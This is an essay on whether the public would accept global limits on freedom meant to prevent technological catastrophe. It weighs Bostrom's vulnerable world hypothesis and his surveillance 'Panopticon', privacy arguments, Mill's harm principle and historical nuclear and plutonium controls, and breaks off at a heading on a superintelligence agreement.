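# Limits on personal freedom under global control of dangerous technologies, and whether the public would accept them

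## What would be restricted, and what public acceptance means

Proposals for preventing a technological catastrophe nearly always include limits on what people may do. Governments already restrict who may hold enriched uranium, and some writers would extend similar restrictions to gene synthesis, artificial intelligence (AI) and certain kinds of scientific knowledge. Many of these limits would have to hold worldwide, because if one laboratory can cause the disaster, a rule that every country but one enforces offers little protection. They would therefore apply to everyone, including people who did not ask for them, who may see no danger, or who would never have misused anything. Whether the public would accept such limits is a separate question from whether they are justified, though the two are easy to confuse.

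The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked whether some level of technology makes devastation almost certain unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The measures he discusses range from background checks on staff in some biological laboratories to real-time surveillance of the whole world, so who would be restricted depends greatly on the measure.

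| Freedom | Example of a limit | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Lockdown or quarantine during an epidemic | Everyone in the area, ill or not |
| Access to information and freedom to research | A ban on nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, from a thought experiment of Bostrom's | A profession: physicists and their students |
| Economic expansion | DNA synthesis available only as a service from a few closely monitored providers | A few firms, and the customers who would rather own a machine |
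| Privacy | Continuous monitoring to catch anyone preparing an attack | Everyone |

The table includes privacy because enforcing the other limits would intrude on it. In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government that tried to ban glass in such a world would need paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and constant digital monitoring. Limits on firms can also restrict everyone else. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that when a state makes a commodity hard to obtain, it restricts the buyer's liberty more than the seller's.

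### Acceptance, acceptability, legitimacy and compliance

A measure has public acceptance when people support or tolerate it, whatever its merits. It is ethically acceptable when good reasons justify it, even if people reject it. Legitimacy belongs to the authority behind the measure. In the normative sense, it is the right to make binding rules, and in the sociological sense, it is the belief that the authority has that right. Compliance means doing what the rule requires, whether out of agreement, habit or fear.

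A case from nuclear policy shows how all four can differ. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, considers plans for several European countries to share one underground store for nuclear waste. Sharing widens the choice of rock formations and leaves fewer sites for people in the far future to dig into by mistake, but one country has to take the others' waste. Suppose a poorer country agrees to do so. The plan then has acceptance, but its acceptability remains doubtful because the agreement may reflect an imbalance of economic or political power. Taebi warns that if acceptance were the only test, waste could flow regularly from richer countries to poorer ones. Suppose also that the host government won a fair election and followed its own law, which gives it a sound normative claim to decide. People in the chosen district may still believe that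 the government had no right to choose for them, in which case the decision lacks sociological legitimacy there. They may nonetheless comply, staying outside the fence because it is guarded.

Taebi lists several ways a community can accept something it should not have to accept. The community may lack the facts. In Louisiana, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them it was a uranium enrichment plant or giving them a numerical estimate of the risk. A company may also consult the wrong people. The same company passed over the communities closest to the proposed sites and consulted others farther away. Compensation may become bribery, or the procedure may be unfair. Some effects also cross borders or fall on later generations, whom nobody can consult.

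When controls apply to dangerous knowledge, it is hard to give the public the facts it lacks. Bostrom notes that a government banning nuclear physics could not explain its reasons in any detail without creating an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. If the public approved such a ban, it would do so on trust.

Public opinion still matters to ethics. Taebi criticizes officials who treat opposition as an obstacle and ask how to secure acceptance instead of why it is missing. Taebi also faults philosophers, because most of their work on risky technology is conceptual and leaves out what the people exposed to a risk know about their own situation. A strong objection in a survey is a reason to reexamine a measure, even though a survey cannot establish that the measure is right.

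Acceptance also depends on who sets the limits. Scheer and Sonnberger, who study energy technologies, argue that people who refuse a technology are fundamentally refusing the actors behind the decision. If that also holds for limits on freedom, people could accept a rule from one authority and reject the same rule from another.

Compliance is the weakest evidence of the four. *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) describes how the South African government came to rely on a private firm, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay out welfare grants. A court challenge proved corrupt practices, but the firm kept the contract because the payments could not stop. Recipients could not refuse the system, so the number of people using it did not show that they accepted it.

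### Two ideas of freedom

How much freedom a control takes away depends on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin, in the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described political liberty as non-interference, "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". He compared it to open doors. Each door that somebody closes makes a person less free, even if that person never meant to try it. Blackford points out in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy* that it takes further argument to settle how large the area of non-interference should be, and Berlin thought that drawing the line involved a good deal of "haggling".

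Philip Pettit, the main living theorist of the rival view, thinks open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, because a person then walks through only with the doorkeeper's permission (Pettit 2024, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*). Freedom as non-domination means that nobody holds unchecked power over a person's choices, even power that goes unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the standard cases against defining freedom as non-interference. Slaves whose kindly master leaves them alone suffer little interference, so by that definition they have a good measure of freedom. A colony that its imperial ruler neglects may live under fewer laws than it will pass for itself after independence, so it could lose freedom by becoming independent. Many people find both results hard to believe.

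A control can do badly on non-interference but well on non-domination, or the reverse. Suppose a legislature orders everyone indoors for six weeks, publishes the rules, lets courts review them and then faces an election. The lockdown removes almost all of people's options, so it does very badly on non-interference, yet it may dominate nobody. Now suppose an agency records everyone's messages and movements and steps in perhaps once in ten years. This removes hardly any options, but it does badly on non-domination if the agency decides for itself whom to look at and what to do with what it finds.

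In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian in the Digital Age*, the historian Quentin Skinner told Biały that people under this kind of power act only by permission and lose liberty as well as privacy. *Nothing to hide so nothing to fear?* reproduces remarks in which Skinner went further, saying that this freedom can be guaranteed only where there is no surveillance.

Pettit's theory leaves more room for restrictions, because a state does not dominate its citizens merely by passing laws that some of them dislike. A state passes his "tough-luck test" if those who lose a decision can put it down to bad luck and have no reason to see in it a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests. This requires that citizens share equal control over decision-makers, through entrenched rights, elections, and courts and media in which people can contest what officials do. A surveillance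 agency could in principle meet that standard, but a secret one would struggle to, because people can only contest what they know about.

The test is even harder to meet for worldwide controls. Pettit works it out for a single society, where citizens can be said to share control equally. No such arrangement exists for the world. A country that must obey limits written by a few powerful states is roughly in the position of the neglected colony, however light the limits are. The party in control doesn't have to be a state. Taylor applies the idea of domination to technology firms whose services people cannot avoid, and Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies it to developers of AI systems for health care and public administration, whose decisions affect people with little ability to challenge them.

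Critics object that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference, since people mind the doorkeeper only because he might shut the door. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master offers that security and is still a master. This seems right, but interference also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imagined community that regulates every detail of life, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Nobody there is at anyone's mercy, but most people would not want to live there. An assessment of controls on technology therefore has to consider both how much they interfere with people and whether they leave people at someone's mercy.

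### The harm principle and improbable disasters

The usual liberal test for when a government may impose such losses is Mill's harm principle, which allows power to be used over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, stress that for Mill preventing harm is necessary to justify coercion but may not be sufficient. They also cite the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's fuller version, in which preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the prohibition would probably work and no equally effective means would do less damage to other values.

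Mill used poison as his example of a dangerous good. If people bought it only to commit murder, the state could ban it, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction affects those buyers too. Mill thought that requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers would lose almost nothing, and a poisoner would find it hard to escape detection. Mill wanted the lightest workable measure because he thought the state's preventive function was "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish. Almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so the state could use prevention to justify restricting almost any freedom.

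A register of purchases deters people who fear being caught, and it suits crimes that a society can survive while the police trace the buyer. Bostrom assumes that a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Fear of being caught would not deter them, and a record of their purchases is useless if the first misuse is the catastrophe. Mill also allowed anyone to stop a person who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime", but that requires knowing who the person is.

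The remaining risk is a small probability of a vast loss, caused by someone unknown. Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. Suppose that a hundred people now alive would cause that if they could. The chance that any given person is one of them is around 1 in 80 million, and no court would restrict a named individual on so weak a suspicion. Yet a control that removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of the event would save 1.2 million lives a year on average. If it removed a one-in-ten-million chance, it would save 120. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth. Even if the probability were known, the harm principle would not specify how much restriction a given level of risk justifies, as *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty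 in a pandemic* notes of Covid-19 measures.

Another problem is whose liberty may be restricted. Bernstein (2026), in *Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle*, separates two readings of Mill's harm principle. The narrow reading lets the state stop actions that harm others or carry a high enough risk of doing so, such as drunk driving. The broad reading lets it restrict any liberty if doing so prevents a harmful state of affairs. Bernstein applies both to compulsory vaccination. One person's refusal makes no meaningful difference to herd immunity, so the narrow reading cannot support a mandate on that ground. The broad reading can, but campaigners have used arguments of the same form to defend bans on same-sex relationships and pornography, and Bernstein doubts that a principle with such uses is still liberal. Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij, whose defence of mandates Bernstein criticises,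 grant in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* that what counts as harm, and which measures are proportionate to it, is far more controversial than the principle itself.

This difficulty is greater for global controls. Each person who refuses a vaccine adds slightly to the collective harm, but a physics student barred from a course, or a citizen whose messages a police computer scans, adds nothing to a massacre that a stranger commits. Only the broad reading therefore permits controls on them.

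Mill was wary of restricting people on suspicion. *Capitalism, COVID‐19 and lockdowns* cites his 1871 testimony against the Contagious Diseases Act, which let police have women they suspected of prostitution examined for disease and confine those who refused. The article infers that Mill would have opposed restricting people during the Covid-19 pandemic just because they might be infected. That inference goes well beyond his testimony, which concerned a law aimed at one group of women. Restrictions are also easier to justify for infection than for intent, because a test can detect infection. Johnson and colleagues see at least an initial justification for restricting healthy carriers of drug-resistant germs once surveillance has identified them, but no test can identify future mass murderers.

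There are four positions on this difficulty. The first is that if a technology put mass destruction within reach of individuals, only a system that watched everyone and could intervene immediately would give general protection. The second is that early control of scarce materials, machines and laboratories can provide most of the protection while leaving ordinary life largely alone. Sceptics hold that the controls would be worse than the danger, since whoever ran them could turn them against the population. The fourth position is that, however grave the threat, limits are legitimate only if the people who live under them have agreed to them or have a real share in deciding them.

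## The case that some technologies would require watching everyone

The main argument for watching everyone comes from Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

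Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, about home-made nuclear bombs, shows what a black ball might look like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists learned only later that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose that glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if the US government had closed its physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Physicists abroad would have discovered it for themselves. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. He calls this the optimistic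 scenario because governments survive and can confiscate materials such as glass, whereas in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. The stronger policing and global governance that it calls for would take the world out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

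1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

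Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable, and surveillance of the whole population is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching everyone help? |
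|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" | Yes, if police can act in time |
| 2a | States or other powerful actors gain by using a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Little, and it might make matters worse |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | Usually unnecessary, since governments can penalize polluters afterwards |
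| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that responsible people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, since nobody is plotting anything |

The danger of a Type-1 technology depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could instead make a pathogen in that time that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

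The other types need different remedies. A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all or nearly all mental tasks, could be a Type-2a danger. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless, and watching the general public with cameras would not change that choice. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may have made past wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. For Type 0, he cites a 1954 American bomb test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If that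 calculation had been the wrong one, policing could not have prevented the disaster.

Even for Type 1, surveillance within one country would not be enough, because an attacker could work from a country that did not watch its citizens. Bostrom compares a state that refused surveillance on grounds of personal freedom, or because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states would have grounds for complaint, and he thinks effective global governance would have to make that state comply. His argument therefore implies that no country may opt out of surveillance, even by a democratic vote.

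### Why milder remedies are not general solutions

Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up selected lines of research instead. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, could make bomb material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He would also slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can give people more time, but it does not remove a danger that lasts because destruction stays easier than defence.

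Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be, so devastating civilization might take one willing user, a hundred, or a million, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), which is about 10 per cent of a range spanning three orders of magnitude, or 5 per cent of one spanning six.

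Restricting materials works when they are scarce but fails when they are as common as glass and batteries. Censorship is at best a temporary measure, since others can rediscover what a government suppresses. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. That leaves preventive policing, which means watching people and intercepting them before they act, as the only general answer to Type 1.

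Bostrom rejects a remedy as a general solution if some possible technology would defeat it. By that standard, a lock that stops nearly every burglar is not a general solution to burglary. He shows that the alternatives to watching everyone leave gaps, but not how likely a technology is to fall into one of them. The strength of the case for watching everyone depends on that likelihood.

### The High-tech Panopticon

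Bostrom illustrates what sufficient policing might look like with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to an officer in a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, while other software and staff monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

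Bostrom calculates that if the system cost around $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that would be $1.15 trillion a year, which is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and in a country with an average income of $1,000 it would take 14 per cent of income unless richer countries paid. Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. Those savings depend on the police using the tags against ordinary crime, so a system used only to prevent mass destruction would not have them to offset its cost.

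Even a well-funded surveillance system could flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,200 people worldwide, is bent on mass destruction, which is at the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible. Suppose also that a detector performs impressively, catching 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagging only one innocent person in 10,000. It would catch about 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag about 820,000 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be plotters.

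In the Panopticon, anyone flagged is questioned first, so most of these people would lose a few minutes and some peace of mind. If a second check cleared 99 per cent of them, only about 8,200 innocent people would remain under suspicion, roughly one for each plotter. But each added check also lets more plotters through. If the second check wrongly cleared 1 per cent of them, another 81 would go free, doubling the number missed.

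Whether 82 misses are tolerable depends on the weapon. If each plotter could destroy a city, the world might lose 82 cities, and if each could kill billions, even one miss would be too many. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,200 plotters, the system could miss no more than about one in 800,000. The calculation is also based on checking each person once, whereas a tag would monitor its wearer all day. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 every day, the monitoring stations would have to handle about 300 million false alarms a year.

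Real accuracy could be better or worse than this, because the tag detects preparations rather than evil intentions. Bostrom says how feasible it is to intercept someone depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. A camera might easily detect someone arranging metal between two sheets of glass, but detecting someone growing a dangerous microbe would be much harder in a laboratory where growing a harmless one looks the same.

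### Whether support would come in time

Bostrom sees two ways people might come to accept such a system. They could drift into it, as each new form of monitoring proved convenient or helped to prevent something that outraged the public, such as child abuse. Or a disaster could frighten them into it. If a few great cities were destroyed, he expects strong public support for a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, the same ratio that the detector above produces. Bostrom offers no survey to support this prediction. Public support also wouldn't show that the policy was justified, because a frightened majority might well support jailing people who each had a 99 per cent chance of being innocent.

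Bostrom thinks the will to act may never appear without such disasters. Even a visible danger may not be enough. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case.

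Public support could also come too late. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, but there might be only days or hours of warning. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a vast scale. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. The public would then have to accept it before seeing the danger, and perhaps without a full explanation, since explaining the danger might be hazardous. He concedes that such a system could make tyranny easier. To reduce that risk, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for each decision.

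Bostrom calls protection against black balls one reason in favour of surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves weighing it against other reasons to further work, so citing him as recommending the Panopticon would be a mistake.

### Persson and Savulescu on privacy

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu came to support surveillance through an argument about moral psychology. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argues that human morality evolved for life in small groups and is a poor guide to problems such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction. *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (Andersson, 2014) quotes a passage in which they add that liberal democracy cannot make up for this weakness. Their main remedy is to improve people's moral dispositions by biological means.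 *Book review* (Sotala, 2012) reports that they also think people should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists who might use weapons of mass destruction.

Persson and Savulescu support this by denying that anyone has a moral right to privacy. In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022), they define such a right as a right that others not acquire information a person reserves for a chosen few. They argue that only actions can violate rights, and that acquiring information is something that happens to people, as when someone with open eyes cannot help seeing what is in front of them. Merely coming to know something about a person therefore cannot violate that person's rights. They test this with the Christian God, a morally perfect being who knows everything about everyone and does not seem to wrong anyone by knowing it.

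Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, answers that a perfectly good God who could choose not to know things would do so wherever a right to privacy required it, unless something more important overrode the right. The example therefore shows at most that other concerns can override a right to privacy, which few people dispute. Lundgren's reply seems sound, but it does little to weaken the case for surveillance, because preventing millions of deaths is the kind of concern that could override a right.

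Persson and Savulescu's own distinctions create more problems for the Panopticon. They accept that the ways people get information, and the ways they use it, can violate rights. Forcing someone to wear a camera is a way of getting information, and sending the police because of what it records is a use, so both could violate rights on their account even if there is no moral right to privacy. They also accept legal rights to privacy where these serve the common good. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they justify laws against stalking this way, since someone who follows another person for weeks probably intends to misuse what they learn. The question is then whether mass surveillance would serve the common good, which denying a moral right to privacy does not answer.

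Sotala thinks Persson and Savulescu overlook much of what privacy is good for. It lets people do harmless things for which others would punish them, and gay people had to rely on it in countries that persecuted them. Persson and Savulescu themselves hold that people give more weight to possible harms than to equal gains. If so, neighbours and employers who could see everything would shun anyone who looked even slightly dangerous. Others would censor themselves to be safe, and behaviour that had been ordinary would begin to look suspicious. Sotala suggests that the resulting misery could outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. That may be true, but it is much harder to believe that it would outweigh the catastrophes that concern Bostrom, which could kill more than a billion people.

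In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu also defend a "God Machine", which would be less intrusive to live with than a tag. This computer would predict people's decisions and block only those to commit atrocities. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom lost. The argument is persuasive if freedom means non-interference, because most people would never notice the machine. If freedom instead means non-domination, its acceptability depends on who decides what counts as an atrocity and whether anyone can challenge that decision.

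### How strong the premises are

Nobody has counted the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom bases his figure of more than one in a million on the general observation that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will do almost anything. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, similarly argue that a huge population is bound to include a few people who want to cause large-scale harm. There is some direct evidence that such people exist. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. But two organizations do not establish a rate per million, and someone who wants a catastrophe also needs the skill and patience to cause one.

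If fewer people wanted mass destruction, the danger would be smaller, but surveillance would be less useful. At a rate of one in a billion, there would be about eight such people in the world, and the detector described above would still flag 820,000 innocent people. Hardly any public would accept flagging about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter. Yet any one of the eight could kill billions if they were able to release a deadly enough pathogen.

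The number of such people may also change. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of them, so expanded surveillance and policing could help produce the people they were meant to catch. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel can make this psychologically believable without being evidence of how often it happens. And if Bostrom's assumption about orders of magnitude is right, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would add only as much risk as halving the number would remove. Ćirković's point is a reason for restraint in policing, but it does not by itself defeat the case for surveillance.

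The argument also depends on the assumption that defence will not keep pace with attack. Persson and Savulescu defend this assumption against the philosopher John Harris, who pointed out that a permanent protection such as smallpox vaccine can save as many lives as a pandemic would have taken. They reply that the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, while someone who released the virus in every major airport could kill hundreds of millions of people much faster. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card but stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. This is a good reason to expect attackers to have an advantage over an unprepared population, but preparation can reduce that advantage. Persson and Savulescu's other example was Ebola, for which the only vaccine they knew of had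 to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019, regulators in Europe and the United States approved a preventive vaccine against the deadliest species of the virus. Bostrom himself recommends better air filtration and monitoring of outbreaks, which do not require knowing in advance which germ to expect, and he says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable.

The remaining alternative to watching everyone is to deal with dangerous technologies one at a time. Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look like a blind draw, when engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones. He concludes that researchers could map future technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Sceptics may say the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. Ćirković replies that engineers have often done what experts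 had called impossible, and that the sceptics bear the burden of proof. But even a good map would be dangerous, because the people Bostrom fears could use it to find these technologies.

Bostrom accepts that targeted measures give partial protection. A new weapon might at first require rare skills and equipment, and during those years, screening job applicants at the relevant laboratories more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk of a destructive person gaining access to it. He warns that this works only in some cases and may stop working when the equipment becomes cheap. So far, though, each of the technologies that worry people most has had a weak point. Nuclear weapons may never have an adequate defence, as Bostrom says, but they require material that is very hard to make. Microbes are much easier to grow, but vaccines, filters and early detection can limit the damage. Watching everyone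 would be necessary only for a technology that anybody could build from common materials and nobody could defend against in time. No such technology is known, but nobody can show that one is impossible.

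## The case for early controls on materials, machines and laboratories

No private group has ever built a nuclear weapon. Governments have prevented it mostly by guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, without having to watch the public. Supporters of upstream control would treat other dangerous technologies the same way, by controlling a scarce input instead of the people who might misuse the product. An enrichment plant is much harder to hide than a person's intentions. The burden then falls on a few mines, factories and laboratories, and most people never meet an inspector. Supporters add that governments have to act early, while the input is still scarce and few people own any of it.

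### International ownership of atomic energy

The first detailed plan of this kind was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which came seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired the committee on the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

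The consultants rejected a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, so a state with its own reactors could obey the treaty for years and then turn the plutonium into bombs. Inspectors would have had to judge what the owners of each plant intended. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would take a job that was only policing.

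They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium, and conduct any research on atomic explosives. States and private firms could keep the harmless activities, such as medical work with radioactive isotopes. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert everyone else and gain no decisive lead.

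International ownership would have made violations easy to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, anyone else who built one would have broken the rules, and nobody would have needed to establish their intentions.

The plan depended on drawing the line between safe and dangerous activities in the right place. The consultants hoped that engineers could "denature" plutonium, making it useless for bombs but still good for fuel, and that states could then safely run many reactors of their own. They were too optimistic, and if the plan had gone ahead, the Authority would have had to take over much more of the nuclear industry than they had expected.

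President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The version Baruch put forward in June 1946 added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to outlaw the bomb and destroy their stocks before working out the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

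Public resistance had little to do with this failure, since hardly any private citizens would have lost anything under either version, while governments would have lost a great deal. Upstream control spares ordinary people by placing the burden on states and large companies, which can refuse it much more easily.

States eventually settled for something weaker, in which they own their nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties, took effect in 1970. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, uses these agreements as precedents. Most observers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan and Israel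 built weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving. Inspection has therefore worked better than the consultants of 1946 feared, but it did not stop these four countries, and four failures would be too many for a technology that could end civilization the first time anyone used it.

### The plutonium debate of the 1970s

By the 1970s the nuclear industry wanted to make plutonium an ordinary commercial fuel. Power companies planned to extract it from spent fuel and reuse it, and several governments were developing breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Trucks and trains would then carry tonnes of plutonium, when several kilograms are enough for a bomb.

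In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), Russell Ayres examined what guarding plutonium would do to civil liberties in the United States. Ayres expected the authorities to start with background checks on workers, then use informers and wiretaps against anyone who might be planning a theft. If plutonium were stolen, Ayres thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. This is a weakness in the claim that early controls leave the public alone. Guarding a factory doesn't disturb people outside it, but the loss of a few kilograms of plutonium would give the police a reason to search every house.

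The journalist Robert Jungk went further in *Der Atomstaat* ("The Atomic State", 1977). Plutonium stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so Jungk thought that governments could never relax security around it, and that the security measures would gradually make the state authoritarian.

The same year, a scandal in West Germany seemed to confirm these fears. Klaus Traube managed the company that was building a breeder reactor at Kalkar. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of links with terrorists, largely because of his acquaintances. One man who had stayed at his house later took part in the 1975 attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna. Agents tapped Traube's telephone, and around New Year 1976 they broke into his house and hid a microphone. They found no evidence of a plot, but Traube lost his job. The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, and he became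 a well-known opponent of nuclear power.

The affair shows how control of a material can turn into control of people. Traube had access to a sensitive plant, so the agents looked into his friends and his private life. But the affair fell short of the permanent tyranny Jungk predicted. It was a single case, in a country where left-wing terrorists were killing public figures, and a free press could still expose it.

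In the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether some technologies require a particular kind of authority. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which has to be under a strict, centralized chain of command for as long as it exists. A society that adopts such a technology must also accept that authority. Winner worried that people would come to see each security measure as a practical necessity and stop asking whether it was compatible with democracy.

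The critics of plutonium concluded that society should do without a technology that would be safe only in a police state. They wanted to stop the means of destruction from spreading, whereas Bostrom's argument begins once those means are within everyone's reach. The critics' remedy was available because plants that separate plutonium are huge and expensive, so a few governments and companies could decide not to build them, but nobody could have made the same decision about glass and batteries.

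Some governments did hold back on plutonium fuel. President Jimmy Carter put off commercial plutonium recycling in the United States indefinitely in 1977, and West Germany never started up its breeder reactor, which was finished by the mid-1980s. Civil liberties were only part of the reason. Carter's main concern was the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and plutonium fuel also turned out to cost more than ordinary uranium fuel.

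France, by contrast, has separated plutonium for decades and uses it in ordinary power reactors. Armed escorts accompany the shipments and officials keep the routes secret, yet France is still a democracy. Ayres and Jungk therefore seem to have overestimated how much day-to-day policing a plutonium industry needs. France's experience is weaker evidence about the emergency Ayres feared most, because nobody there has stolen enough plutonium for a bomb.

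### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

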